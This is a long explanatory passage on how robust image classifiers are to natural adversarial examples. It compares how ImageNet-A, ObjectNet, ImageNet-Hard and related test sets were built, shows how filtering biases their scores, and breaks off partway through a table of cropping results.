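# Robustness of Image Classifiers to Natural Adversarial Examples

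## What natural adversarial examples are

A natural adversarial example is an unmodified real-world image that people classify correctly but an image classifier gets wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes unedited photographs of an American alligator swimming. The classifier's prediction jumped between largely unrelated classes from one frame to the next, and classifiers labeled other such photographs "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

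The alligator belongs to ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such photographs in 200 classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues assembled by keeping pictures that one popular network, ResNet-50, got wrong. The definition holds only roughly across the whole set. They estimate that their own graduate students classify about 90% of the images correctly, so people perhaps misclassify one picture in ten as well. An image is also adversarial only relative to some classifier, since a different network may classify it correctly. In practice, the failures largely carried over. DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose the images, got about 2% of them right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more right on everyday ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

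### Classifiers, ImageNet and standard accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes the grid of numbers in a digital picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers also rescale the scores to be positive and add up to one, and people often read the rescaled scores as confidence. The list normally has no entry for "none of these", so a classifier that fails to recognize the alligator in the water still outputs a class from the list, such as "cliff".

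The usual list of classes comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs used in an annual competition from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that most later work uses, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Many of the classes are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog. The organisers gathered pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid people online to vote on whether each one showed the intended class. When they inspected 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

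Each image has a single label, even when it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labeled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where an algorithm cannot determine which fruit the label names. They therefore let each algorithm return five labels and counted the image as correct if any of them matched. The top-5 error is the share of images that fail this test. The stricter top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is wrong. Both measures ranked the ImageNet competition entries in the same order. From here on, *standard accuracy* means top-1 accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation images. It is 56.5% for AlexNet, the network that won the competition in 2012, and 76.1% for ResNet-50, based on the error rates in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich,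 2019).

The winning top-5 error on this benchmark fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The usual figure for human error is 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first result to beat it, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The warning was sound, because the 5.1% came from one trained annotator, who mostly either confused closely related classes, such as breeds of dog, or didn't realise that a class was on the list. These mistakes have little to do with how well people see. ImageNet-A leaves out most of the distinctions that people get wrong. It uses classes that would be egregious to confuse, such as Persian cat and candle, and people do far better than classifiers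 on them.

### Perturbed and corrupted images

For most of its history the phrase "adversarial example" has meant something else: an image to which someone has added a small, computed change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known recipe. Take an image x with correct label y and a network with parameters θ, and let J(θ, x, y) be the quantity that training minimises, which is large when the network is wrong. Compute, for every pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it would increase J. Then move every value by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

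η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), and the new image is x + η.

In their demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a person, but the network's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon". This widely reproduced example also appears in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

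Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small change matters because its effects add up across the inputs. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average absolute value m. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. Each change is too small to see, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and the changes all push the sum in the same direction. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

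Synthetic corruptions are cruder than adversarial perturbations and are not fitted to a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich used algorithms to apply 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including blur, noise, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions it is likely to meet, whereas perturbation robustness is its worst-case accuracy when an opponent picks the most harmful change within a size limit.

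Unlike the perturbed panda and the blurred dog, a natural adversarial example has no clean original. Comparing an altered image with its original shows an experimenter exactly what made the classifier fail. The alligator's pose, the water, the lighting and the framing all come together in one image, so an experimenter has to infer which of them was responsible.

Protection against one kind of failure does not bring protection against the other. The standard defence against perturbations is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that are attacked during training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.17% for a plain one. Such a small difference between near-zero scores is weak evidence on its own, but *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues,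 2023) compared 55 models under both kinds of test and found the same conflict. For a given network design, adversarial training improved resistance to perturbations but lowered accuracy on most of the shifted test sets.

The word "adversarial" fits an unaltered photograph a little awkwardly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as one produced by a well-crafted small perturbation. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) include any input, perturbed or not, that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this definition and call their images adversarial because one can select real images adversarially without altering them. On a strict reading, then, misclassifying an alligator photograph encountered by chance is just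 an error, but the looser usage has stuck.

### Why failures matter without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues make their case with stop signs. In much research on perturbations, a vandal alters a sign so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it, but the same vandal could knock the sign over. Even without a vandal, a car has to cope with signs blown down by the wind, junctions that lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a detector that resists invisible perturbations if it does worse on real, unaltered signs as a result.

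Natural failures can occur without a motivated, skilled attacker if a system processes enough images, and deployed systems process a great many. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports on a lawsuit over a camera system that searches school surveillance footage for guns. The system allegedly mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun in October 2025, and the complaint alleges that police then held four teenagers at gunpoint. The district had connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras, enough that even a very rare error will eventually occur. The case is an imperfect illustration because the system is not an ImageNet classifier and the harm also depended on how people handled the alert, which had already been cancelled.

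### Distribution shift

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that test images come from the same source as training images. A *distribution shift* is any departure from that. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) describes the data as a mixture of domains, such as individual hospitals or wildlife cameras. The mixture can change in two ways. The test data may come from new domains, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals is used at another. Or the domains may stay the same while their proportions change, which can reveal that the model was always weak on some of them. In one *WILDS* example, a satellite land-use classifier was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

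A shift in the data does not always reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues also examined datasets with real shifts, including driving scenes from different locations, but left them out of their benchmark because accuracy hardly fell. A difference between images therefore does not by itself explain a low score. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a network computes on two collections of images. The distance is about 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. This is a large shift, but the distance does not identify which part of it lowers accuracy.

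### Representations and model families

Half of the evidence on robustness concerns those features. A neural network transforms an image in layers. Just before the output, it produces a list of numbers, or vector, called the network's *representation* of the image. In ResNet-50 this vector has 2,048 numbers. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these numbers, so images with similar vectors tend to get similar scores. One can therefore treat the distance between two vectors as a measure of how dissimilar the images are.

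*Representational alignment* is how closely the similarities in a model's feature space match those of people, a brain or another model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that researchers were already using distances between network features to estimate how different two images look to people. They also noted that perturbed images undermine this approach, because a network may assign two images that no person can tell apart to different classes.

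Four kinds of model recur in this literature. Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, slide small learned filters across the image and combine the results over many layers into larger patterns. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and, at each layer, update every patch with information from all the others. Image-text models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn from pictures and their captions, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. Self-supervised models, such as Meta's DINO, learn from unlabeled images by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. The first two categories describe how a network is built and the other two how it learns, so a model can belong to more than one, as when CLIP uses a vision transformer. When CLIP does better than ResNet-50 on a test, the cause can be hard to isolate because the two may differ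 in design, training data and training goal.

DINO is trained without ImageNet's class labels, so measuring its accuracy requires an extra step, such as a *linear probe*. The experimenter keeps the network fixed, computes its representation of each labelled training image, and fits a linear classifier to those vectors. The result shows how much class information a linear classifier can extract from the representation. CLIP can also be tested by *zero-shot classification*. The experimenter writes a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of an American alligator", turns the phrases into vectors with CLIP's text encoder, and assigns each image to the phrase whose vector is most similar. "Zero-shot" means that the method uses no labelled examples from the benchmark, although CLIP's web training data probably includes many captioned photos of alligators. The two methods can give different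 accuracies for the same network, because a linear probe learns from ImageNet's training images and can pick up their quirks, while zero-shot classification doesn't use those images.

Standard accuracy is the easiest thing to find out about any of these models, and almost everyone reports it, but early figures give reason to doubt that it predicts how a model will do on hard images. VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, has a standard accuracy of 72.4%, about 16 points above AlexNet's, yet on ImageNet-A Hendrycks and colleagues measured 2.11% for VGG-19 and 1.77% for AlexNet. Both scores are so close to zero that there is little room for a difference to show. Models can differ a good deal on these images, since the same team's best vision transformer reached 28.2%.

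The other question is whether knowing how closely a network's representations resemble ours helps predict how well it handles hard images, once we know its ordinary accuracy. It might, because a network that represents images as people do may fail and succeed on the same images as people. But a correlation between similarity and robustness would not be enough to show this, because more accurate models may also have more human-like representations. In that case, the similarity score would add no information about hard images beyond ordinary accuracy.

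## How the hard test sets were built

A low score on a test set may reflect how the images were chosen as much as any weakness in the classifier. Researchers have chosen images for hard ImageNet test sets in two main ways. Some ran a network over a large pool of pictures and kept the ones it got wrong. Others decided what kind of picture they wanted, collected examples, and only then tested networks on them.

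### ImageNet-A

*Adversarial filtration* means discarding every candidate image that a chosen network, the *filter model*, classifies correctly. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues chose ResNet-50 as the filter model because it was widely used.

Before any images were collected, ImageNet's 1,000 classes were cut to 200. The cut removed very similar classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, and rare ones, such as "snow leopard". It also removed products that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), and classes that usually form the backdrop ("valley"). Groups of classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee", "honeycomb" and "bee house", were not kept whole. The remaining 200 still cover most of ImageNet's broad categories.

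The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where users post and identify animals and plants. Users' labels and tags served as provisional class labels. ImageNet's test images would not have been enough, because the first round of filtering would have left none for some classes.

That first round used two versions of ResNet-50, both trained on the full set of 1,000 classes. The team trained one of them further on the 200 chosen classes and ignored the other's scores for the 800 dropped classes. Each network then classified ten crops of every picture (in the usual procedure, the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each). The team removed a picture if either network got even one crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, even when another class scored higher.

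Some confusions, such as that between Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a variety of errors, so in a second round they allowed each confusion to appear at most 15 times. Graduate students then memorised the class list so that they would notice if a picture contained a second class. Over several months, they chose 7,500 images that were clear, correctly labelled and showed only one of the classes.

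The dragonfly class shows how much the filtering discards. The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, or 11%, and a cap of 15 pictures per wrong label cut these to 1,452, which means the networks must have mistaken those dragonflies for at least 97 different things. The students picked 80 of the 1,452, and could have picked hundreds more if they had had time to go through them.

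About one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs reached the test set, so a score of 2% on ImageNet-A does not show how often a classifier would fail on a new dragonfly photograph. The cap also makes the mixture of errors artificial, because a mistake that a network makes constantly gets no more places in the set than one it makes fifteen times in eighty thousand photographs.

The filter models score zero or close to it because images were kept only if those models got them wrong. The plain ResNet-50 that scored 2.17% was a fresh copy that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch as a fairer baseline. VGG-16 scored 2.63%, and SqueezeNet, a very small network, scored 1.12%. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%. The estimate of about 90% for people is based on the project's own graduate students. Graduate students had also selected the images and memorized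 the class list to do it, so someone new to the 200 names would probably do somewhat worse.

### Why the errors carried over to other networks

DenseNet-121's accuracy fell from its usual 90% or so to 2% on images selected for ResNet-50's errors. The selection procedure doesn't guarantee that a second network will fail on the same images. If the two networks made their mistakes independently, DenseNet-121's accuracy would have stayed at about 90%.

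Most of the difficulty probably came from the filter, rather than from iNaturalist and Flickr pictures being harder for every network than ImageNet's own. The filter removed 89% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures. One correct crop out of twenty was enough to remove a picture, but a uniformly difficult pool would still not have shrunk that much. The remaining pictures were also hard for networks that had played no part in the selection.

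This was a surprise, because similar attempts had gone differently. Researchers who build language tests had already been filtering examples against a model, and as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, examples that defeated the language model BERT did not reliably defeat GPT-1, an older and weaker one. Their filtering was also less strict, because it removed only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest. Su and colleagues had found in 2018 that most images with perturbations computed to fool one network fool only closely related networks. There was some earlier evidence of different networks failing on the same pictures, but it came from synthetic images and artificial distortions, as Basart notes in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis about ImageNet-A and several related test sets. Basart helped to build ImageNet-A.

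The 15% rule probably helped, because it removes pictures for which ResNet-50 gives substantial probability to both the right class and a wrong one, and a slightly different network would tend to get those pictures right.

The fresh copy of ResNet-50 shares its design and training data with the filter models, and differs from them mainly through chance differences in training. If those differences had caused most of the selected errors, the new copy would have recovered much of its usual accuracy, but it recovered only about two points. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, recovered the same amount, so the errors do not seem to be specific to the ResNet design either. The networks all used convolutions and were trained on ImageNet, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the effects of these two factors.

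How far the errors transfer to other models depends on the definition of transfer. Basart uses a strict one, which requires an unseen model to do about as badly as the filter model, "not significantly better". DenseNet-121 meets this definition, but DeiT-base, the vision transformer that scored 28.2%, does not, although it was also trained only on ImageNet. Neither does Res2Net-152, a newer convolutional design that scored 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues still describe their images as transferring to vision transformers, which is true in a looser sense, since 28% is far below 90%. But the near-total failure that made ImageNet-A famous was limited to a particular generation of convolutional networks.

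### ImageNet-O and objects of unknown classes

The same team also used filtration to build ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that tests a classifier's confidence rather than its accuracy. The images show objects outside the classifier's list of classes, so it can't label them correctly, but its confidence can be low. An engineer could then use low confidence to detect unfamiliar objects. This method fails on the ImageNet-O images because classifiers label them with high confidence.

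To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, the larger collection from which the usual 1,000 classes come, and removed all images belonging to those classes. They kept the remaining images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected clear ones by hand. The resulting set includes images of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not one of the 1,000 classes although triceratops is, as well as verdigris and the photosphere of the sun. Earlier tests took their unfamiliar images from unrelated collections of textures or scenes, or used synthetic blobs. A program could distinguish some of these from ImageNet pictures by their local image statistics, without recognising anything in them. Using ImageNet-22K avoids this problem because the same people collected its pictures in the same way.

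The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). The test mixes the 2,000 unfamiliar images with ordinary validation images of 200 familiar classes and ranks them all by the network's confidence in its top answer, least confident first. Images above a cut-off in this ranking are flagged as unfamiliar. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar, and *recall* is the share of all unfamiliar images that are flagged. Plotting precision against recall at every cut-off gives the curve. A network that was less confident about every unfamiliar image than about any familiar one would score 100%.

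Chance level is about 16.7% because the test combines 2,000 unfamiliar images with 10,000 familiar ones (50 ImageNet validation images for each of 200 classes). If the images are ranked at random, about one in six of those flagged will be unfamiliar, wherever the cut-off is set.

ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, DenseNet-121 16.1% and AlexNet 15.4%, all slightly worse than ranking the images at random. The images were chosen because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, so a similar network will rank many of them as less unusual than ordinary pictures of familiar things. DeiT-base had the best result in the original tests, at 24.8%.

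Hendrycks and colleagues advise using ImageNet-O only for models trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a restriction that ImageNet-A lacks. They explain that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, because that training data includes the "unknown" classes. Images and captions from the web very likely include most of these objects too, so a good score from a model trained on them would be hard to interpret.

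### ImageNetV2 and selection bias

Selection can change the difficulty of a test set even when nobody is trying to make it hard. Recht and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the construction of ImageNet's test set as faithfully as possible, to see how classifiers would do on new images of the same kind. Their test set, ImageNetV2, has ten images per class. Borji (2021) reports in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that accuracy fell by about 11 points on ImageNetV2.

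The difficulty of the new images was very sensitive to how people had vetted them. Classifiers' lower accuracy on these images therefore did not necessarily show that years of competition on the same test images had tuned classifiers to those images and made them worse on any others. Recht and colleagues showed candidate pictures to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and recorded how many agreed that a picture showed the intended class. As Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the result, matching the difficulty of the original test set meant choosing the pictures that the workers found easiest and most obvious.

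Engstrom and colleagues (2020) then identified a statistical bias in the matching. Suppose ten workers look at a picture and eight say yes. ImageNet's own test images had already been vetted once, and nearly all are clear examples, so one that gets eight yeses is probably a clear picture that scored low by chance. Raw search results include many doubtful pictures, and one that gets eight yeses there is more often a doubtful picture that scored high by chance. Matching the two sets by score therefore makes the new set somewhat less clear than the old one. After accounting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues put the real fall in accuracy at less than 3.6 points, about a third of the original figure.

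Nobody looked at a classifier's errors when choosing these images, yet a slight shift in how easily people recognise them moved accuracy by several points. A bias of this size is far too small to explain the drop on ImageNet-A, which can exceed 50 points, but it could explain the difference between any two test sets whose scores are only a few points apart.

### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, collected new photographs instead of using existing ones. Pictures that people post online for others to see tend to show a chair upright, from the side, in a room where one expects a chair. A network can learn these patterns and do well on any test set that shares them. To remove these confounds, the team chose the background, the object's orientation and the camera's viewpoint at random.

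Workers on Mechanical Turk took the photographs at home with their phones. Each worker received a list of ten kinds of object and chose one they had. The app then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. It showed the rotation with a box that had two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and turned from its normal position to the required one. The box then stayed on the screen as an overlay while the worker lined up the object with it. Most workers matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees. The team never showed a picture of the object, to avoid steering workers towards one particular style of chair, for example.

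The team rejected about 48% of the 95,824 photographs that 5,982 workers sent in. The most common problem was that workers without the object photographed a picture of it on a screen (23%). The team removed these because networks classify them very easily. Another 20% came from places that employ many workers on the same premises, where the same backgrounds would recur. The finished set has 50,000 images in 313 classes. Only the 113 classes that are also in ImageNet can be used to test an ImageNet classifier directly.

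Barbu and colleagues also tried to keep ObjectNet's images out of training data, where test images tend to end up. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms of use forbid tuning any model on its images. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which identifies it if it appears in a training collection. Users must remove the border before testing.

Six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), were tested on the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet images of the same classes. In a preliminary test, seven people were around 95% accurate, but they were asked which objects were present in the scene, which may be more forgiving than asking for a single label.

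Every photograph comes with a record of its room, viewpoint and rotation, so the effect of each can be estimated. For ResNet-152, Barbu and colleagues report gaps between the best and worst settings of about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint, and they conclude that these account for much of the fall in accuracy. Their method exaggerates the gaps, because they ranked the settings by the network's measured accuracy within each class and then averaged over classes. An average class has about 160 photographs. If these were spread evenly over four rooms, and the network were right 30% of the time in every room, its measured accuracy on the 40 photographs from each room would typically differ from 30% by about 7 points by chance. The best room would then beat the worst by about 15 points on average, even though the background had no effect.

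This kind of luck has less effect on classes that the network nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so it may not explain all of the reported gap for background, though it could explain much of it. The same objection applies to the finding that accuracy returns almost to ImageNet levels on the better-performing settings, if those settings were identified from the same results. ObjectNet allows a cleaner analysis that needs no sorting, because researchers can decide in advance to compare, for example, upright chairs with overturned ones.

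A further experiment tested whether networks did poorly only because these photographs looked different from their training images. The team made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on part of it. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight training images per class, 45% with sixteen, and 50% with sixty-four. Barbu and colleagues contrast this with a survey of eleven other datasets, where eight images per class typically added 37 points. The gains are only loosely comparable, because the survey's baseline was a network trained on one image per class, while the ObjectNet baseline had already learned the shared classes from many ImageNet images. This problem matters less for the result on all 313 classes, since most of them were new to the network, and accuracy reached only 31% even with sixty-four images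 per class. Retraining only the last layer is a linear probe, so the low scores suggest that the network's representation does not separate the classes well for many of these photographs.

Borji reanalysed ObjectNet and found that part of its difficulty came from how the classifiers were tested. They had received the whole photograph, which may show several household objects, although only one counts as correct. When Borji cropped the pictures to the labelled object, the networks recovered about 10 to 15 points of the lost accuracy. Some labels were also wrong or hard to tell apart from other labels. Borji still concluded that ObjectNet is very hard for the networks.

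The original paper partly answers the complaint about labels. The team had every image checked by hand, and workers tended to be either almost always right or almost always wrong, so an odd-looking picture from a reliable worker most likely does show the intended object. But Barbu and colleagues told the checkers to reject only clear violations, because strict checking would have favoured pictures that people find easy. This is sensible in a test of difficulty, but it lets more mistakes through. Checking also doesn't help where two class names fit the same object equally well.

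Workers could not photograph anything alive, dangerous, fixed to the wall or too heavy to turn over, so ObjectNet has no alligators or lorries. Some correlations also remain after randomisation. People are more likely to hold certain objects in their hands, and some objects cannot be balanced on a corner, so rotation still depends partly on the class.

### Renditions and sketches

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch vary the medium in which objects are depicted. ImageNet-R ("R" for renditions) contains 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, in forms such as cartoons, sculptures, tattoos and toys. Basart describes it as a test that emphasizes shape over texture. A tattoo of a goldfish, for example, has the outline of a goldfish but the texture of skin. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes.

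Few of the pictures in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch fit the usual idea of a natural adversarial example, because few are photographs of the actual object. They are still useful for comparison because the builders chose them by type of picture, so a low score can't result from selecting images that a filter model got wrong. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured ResNet-50 at 35.4% on ImageNet-R and 22.9% on ImageNet-Sketch.

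### ImageNet-Hard

By 2023, the images filtered for ImageNet-A in 2019 had become much easier for newer models. Taesiri and colleagues measured 71.3% accuracy on the set for a large version of CLIP. They responded by using CLIP to filter a new set of hard images from existing test sets.

ImageNet-Hard draws on ImageNet itself, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. To rule out failures that came only from bad framing, its creators resized each image to 36 scales, cropped each resized copy at nine positions, and kept the image only if CLIP got all 324 versions wrong. They also added ImageNet photographs with six kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog, snow and impulse noise, so the set is not purely a collection of natural adversarial examples.

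This left 13,925 images. The team removed 295 that were plainly impossible, including an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". The first author reviewed the other 13,630 and marked 3,133 as doubtful. Three students judged all the doubtful images, and 38 more judged 50 each. A doubtful image stayed if all three main judges accepted it, or if two did and every additional judge who had seen it agreed. This rule removed 2,280 images. Finally, the team dropped 370 images from pairs of classes that hardly differ, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "tub" and "bathtub", leaving 10,980.

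Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are still wrong or questionable. They attribute the noise to the source datasets, but filtering also concentrates it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are mislabelled, and a good classifier makes mistakes on 300 of the rest. It will also be marked wrong on nearly all the mislabelled images, because it identifies them correctly. A filter that keeps only the images marked wrong will therefore keep about 400, of which a quarter are mislabelled, up from 1% in the original set. A better classifier makes this worse because it makes fewer real mistakes, so mislabelled images form a larger share of those kept. Even a perfect classifier would lose perhaps 15 points on ImageNet-Hard because of bad labels. ImageNet-A is open to the same problem in principle, but its images were selected by hand over several months, which helped guard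 against it.

EfficientNet-L2 had the highest score in the original tests, 39.0%. It is a very large convolutional network that takes images of 800 by 800 pixels and has a standard accuracy of 88.4%. All the networks that take images of the usual 224 by 224 pixels scored below 19%.

### What a score on each kind of set can measure

Taesiri and colleagues tested the same six networks on nearly all of these sets, so their results show how the choice of images affects the ranking. The figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent.

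| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 1.8 | 14.2 | 21.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 2.7 | 28.3 | 27.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5 | 1.4 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 10.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 0.2 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) | 75.8 | 9.6 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
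| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 87.7 | 58.2 | 1.9 |

(Scores in different columns are not directly comparable. The chance levels that Taesiri and colleagues give imply a choice among 200 classes for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, 113 for ObjectNet and 1,000 for ImageNet-Sketch, and a shorter list of possible answers makes the task easier.)

ImageNet-A was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and ImageNet-Hard to keep images that CLIP misclassified. Each model's low score on the set it filtered therefore reflects how the images were selected, not how robust the model is. ResNet-50 comes last on ImageNet-A, behind AlexNet, which it beats by almost 20 points on ordinary images. CLIP comes last on ImageNet-Hard, also behind AlexNet, although it leads on every other hard set by at least 30 points.

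Filtering seems to lower the scores of models related to the filter model too, so deleting only its row would not make the other scores trustworthy. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scored 2.0% on ImageNet-Hard. Taesiri and colleagues also tested 68 models from OpenCLIP, an independent family built and trained along the same lines, and all scored below 16%. The much smaller ViT-B/32, trained to predict ImageNet's classes, scored 18.5%. Image-text models may be worse on such pictures in general, but a simpler explanation is that the set consists of images CLIP got wrong, and these models make many of the same mistakes.

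Someone who relied on a single hard set to compare ResNet-50 with ViT-B/32 could be misled about whether transformers are more robust. Both models have a standard accuracy of 75.75%. The vision transformer is far ahead on ImageNet-A, where the filter helps it, but ResNet-50 leads by five points on ObjectNet, where no network's errors influenced the choice of pictures. The vision transformer is ahead again on renditions and sketches, where it gets no help from a filter. The difference between the two models is real but depends on the kind of image, and ImageNet-A is the worst of these sets for measuring it.

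Filtering is still an easy way to find pictures that current networks misclassify, and it finds problems that nobody had thought to look for. A model's score on a filtered set measures how far it shares the filter model's weaknesses. The score is not a fixed measure of difficulty, because a different filter model would have left a different set of pictures. For this reason, *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) presents a small, hand-picked test set that is independent of any model. The set includes cats and cows, which almost everyone recognises, but the networks tested on it still did far worse than on ImageNet.

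Image difficulty can also be measured by testing people. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), members of the ObjectNet group flashed images on a screen and asked people to classify the object. They measured each image's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, the shortest flash long enough for recognition. This measure does not change as networks improve, and researchers can use it to check whether a network makes its errors on images that people also find hard.

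Controlled collection can test narrower questions than filtering can, such as whether an object's orientation affects accuracy. Barbu and colleagues assigned rooms, viewpoints and rotations at random, so a difference in accuracy between overturned and upright chairs is good evidence that orientation caused it, to the extent that the randomisation held. A filtered set can't support that inference, because its pictures differ from ordinary ones in many ways at once. But the evidence from controlled collection covers only the factors that were varied, and only objects that a person can pick up and turn over at home.

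## Inspecting the images that classifiers get wrong

To find out why classifiers fail on hard photographs, researchers have examined the failures one at a time and have cropped or masked the photographs to see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

### What the failures look like

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate pictures while assembling ImageNet-A, and described the mistakes they kept seeing. Some networks applied a concept too broadly, labelling metal as sundials, thin radiating lines as harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), tricycles as bicycles, and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators. Other mistakes, including some of those on dragonflies, seemed to depend on colour and texture. In a third group, the label was for something that often appears with what was pictured. Snow was labelled as a shovel, wood as a nail, a hummingbird feeder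 as a hummingbird, and leafy branches as a capuchin monkey.

These are untested observations. Nobody removed the snow to see whether the network would still predict "shovel", or counted how often each kind of mistake occurs. Testing whether snow makes a network more likely to predict "shovel" would also require the snowy pictures that it classified correctly, which the filter had already removed.

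Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, applied Grad-CAM to 100 random ImageNet-A pictures. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the parts of a picture that contributed most to a given class score. The network, a relative of ResNet-50, got six pictures right. For about 70% of the others, the region highlighted for the wrong answer did not overlap the object. For example, the network classified a lynx on a wooden bridge as a "park bench", and the heatmap highlighted the bridge. This fits the idea that backgrounds mislead classifiers, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because once the network has answered "park bench", Grad-CAM would highlight the bridge whether or not the network could have recognised the lynx without it.

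Taesiri and colleagues edited the background, though in ordinary ImageNet pictures. When they masked everything outside the object's bounding box, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 68.0%. When they masked the object instead, the network still got 6.2% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore carry usable information, but on ordinary pictures the network relies mostly on the object.

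### Cropping to the object

Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-A with ImageNet by eye and suggested three possible causes for the low scores. A picture may contain several objects, because ImageNet-A excludes pictures showing two of the 200 classes but not pictures with other distracting things in them. The object may be so small that little of it remains when the picture is shrunk to the network's input size. The background may also be unusual for the object, as when a stingray is photographed on the shore. Taesiri and colleagues later ran an object detector on both sets and found that ImageNet-A pictures contained more objects on average, which gives some support to the first cause.

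To test the idea, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each ImageNet-A picture. The volunteers dropped 127 pictures that showed several classes or whose object they could not recognise even when they knew the label (one "ambulance" picture had no ambulance in it). Li and colleagues then cropped the remaining 7,373 pictures to the boxes and ran six networks on them without further training.

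| Network | Whole picture (%) | Cropped to object (%) | Share of the gap to 90% that cropping closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 28% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 29% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 34.8 | 34% |
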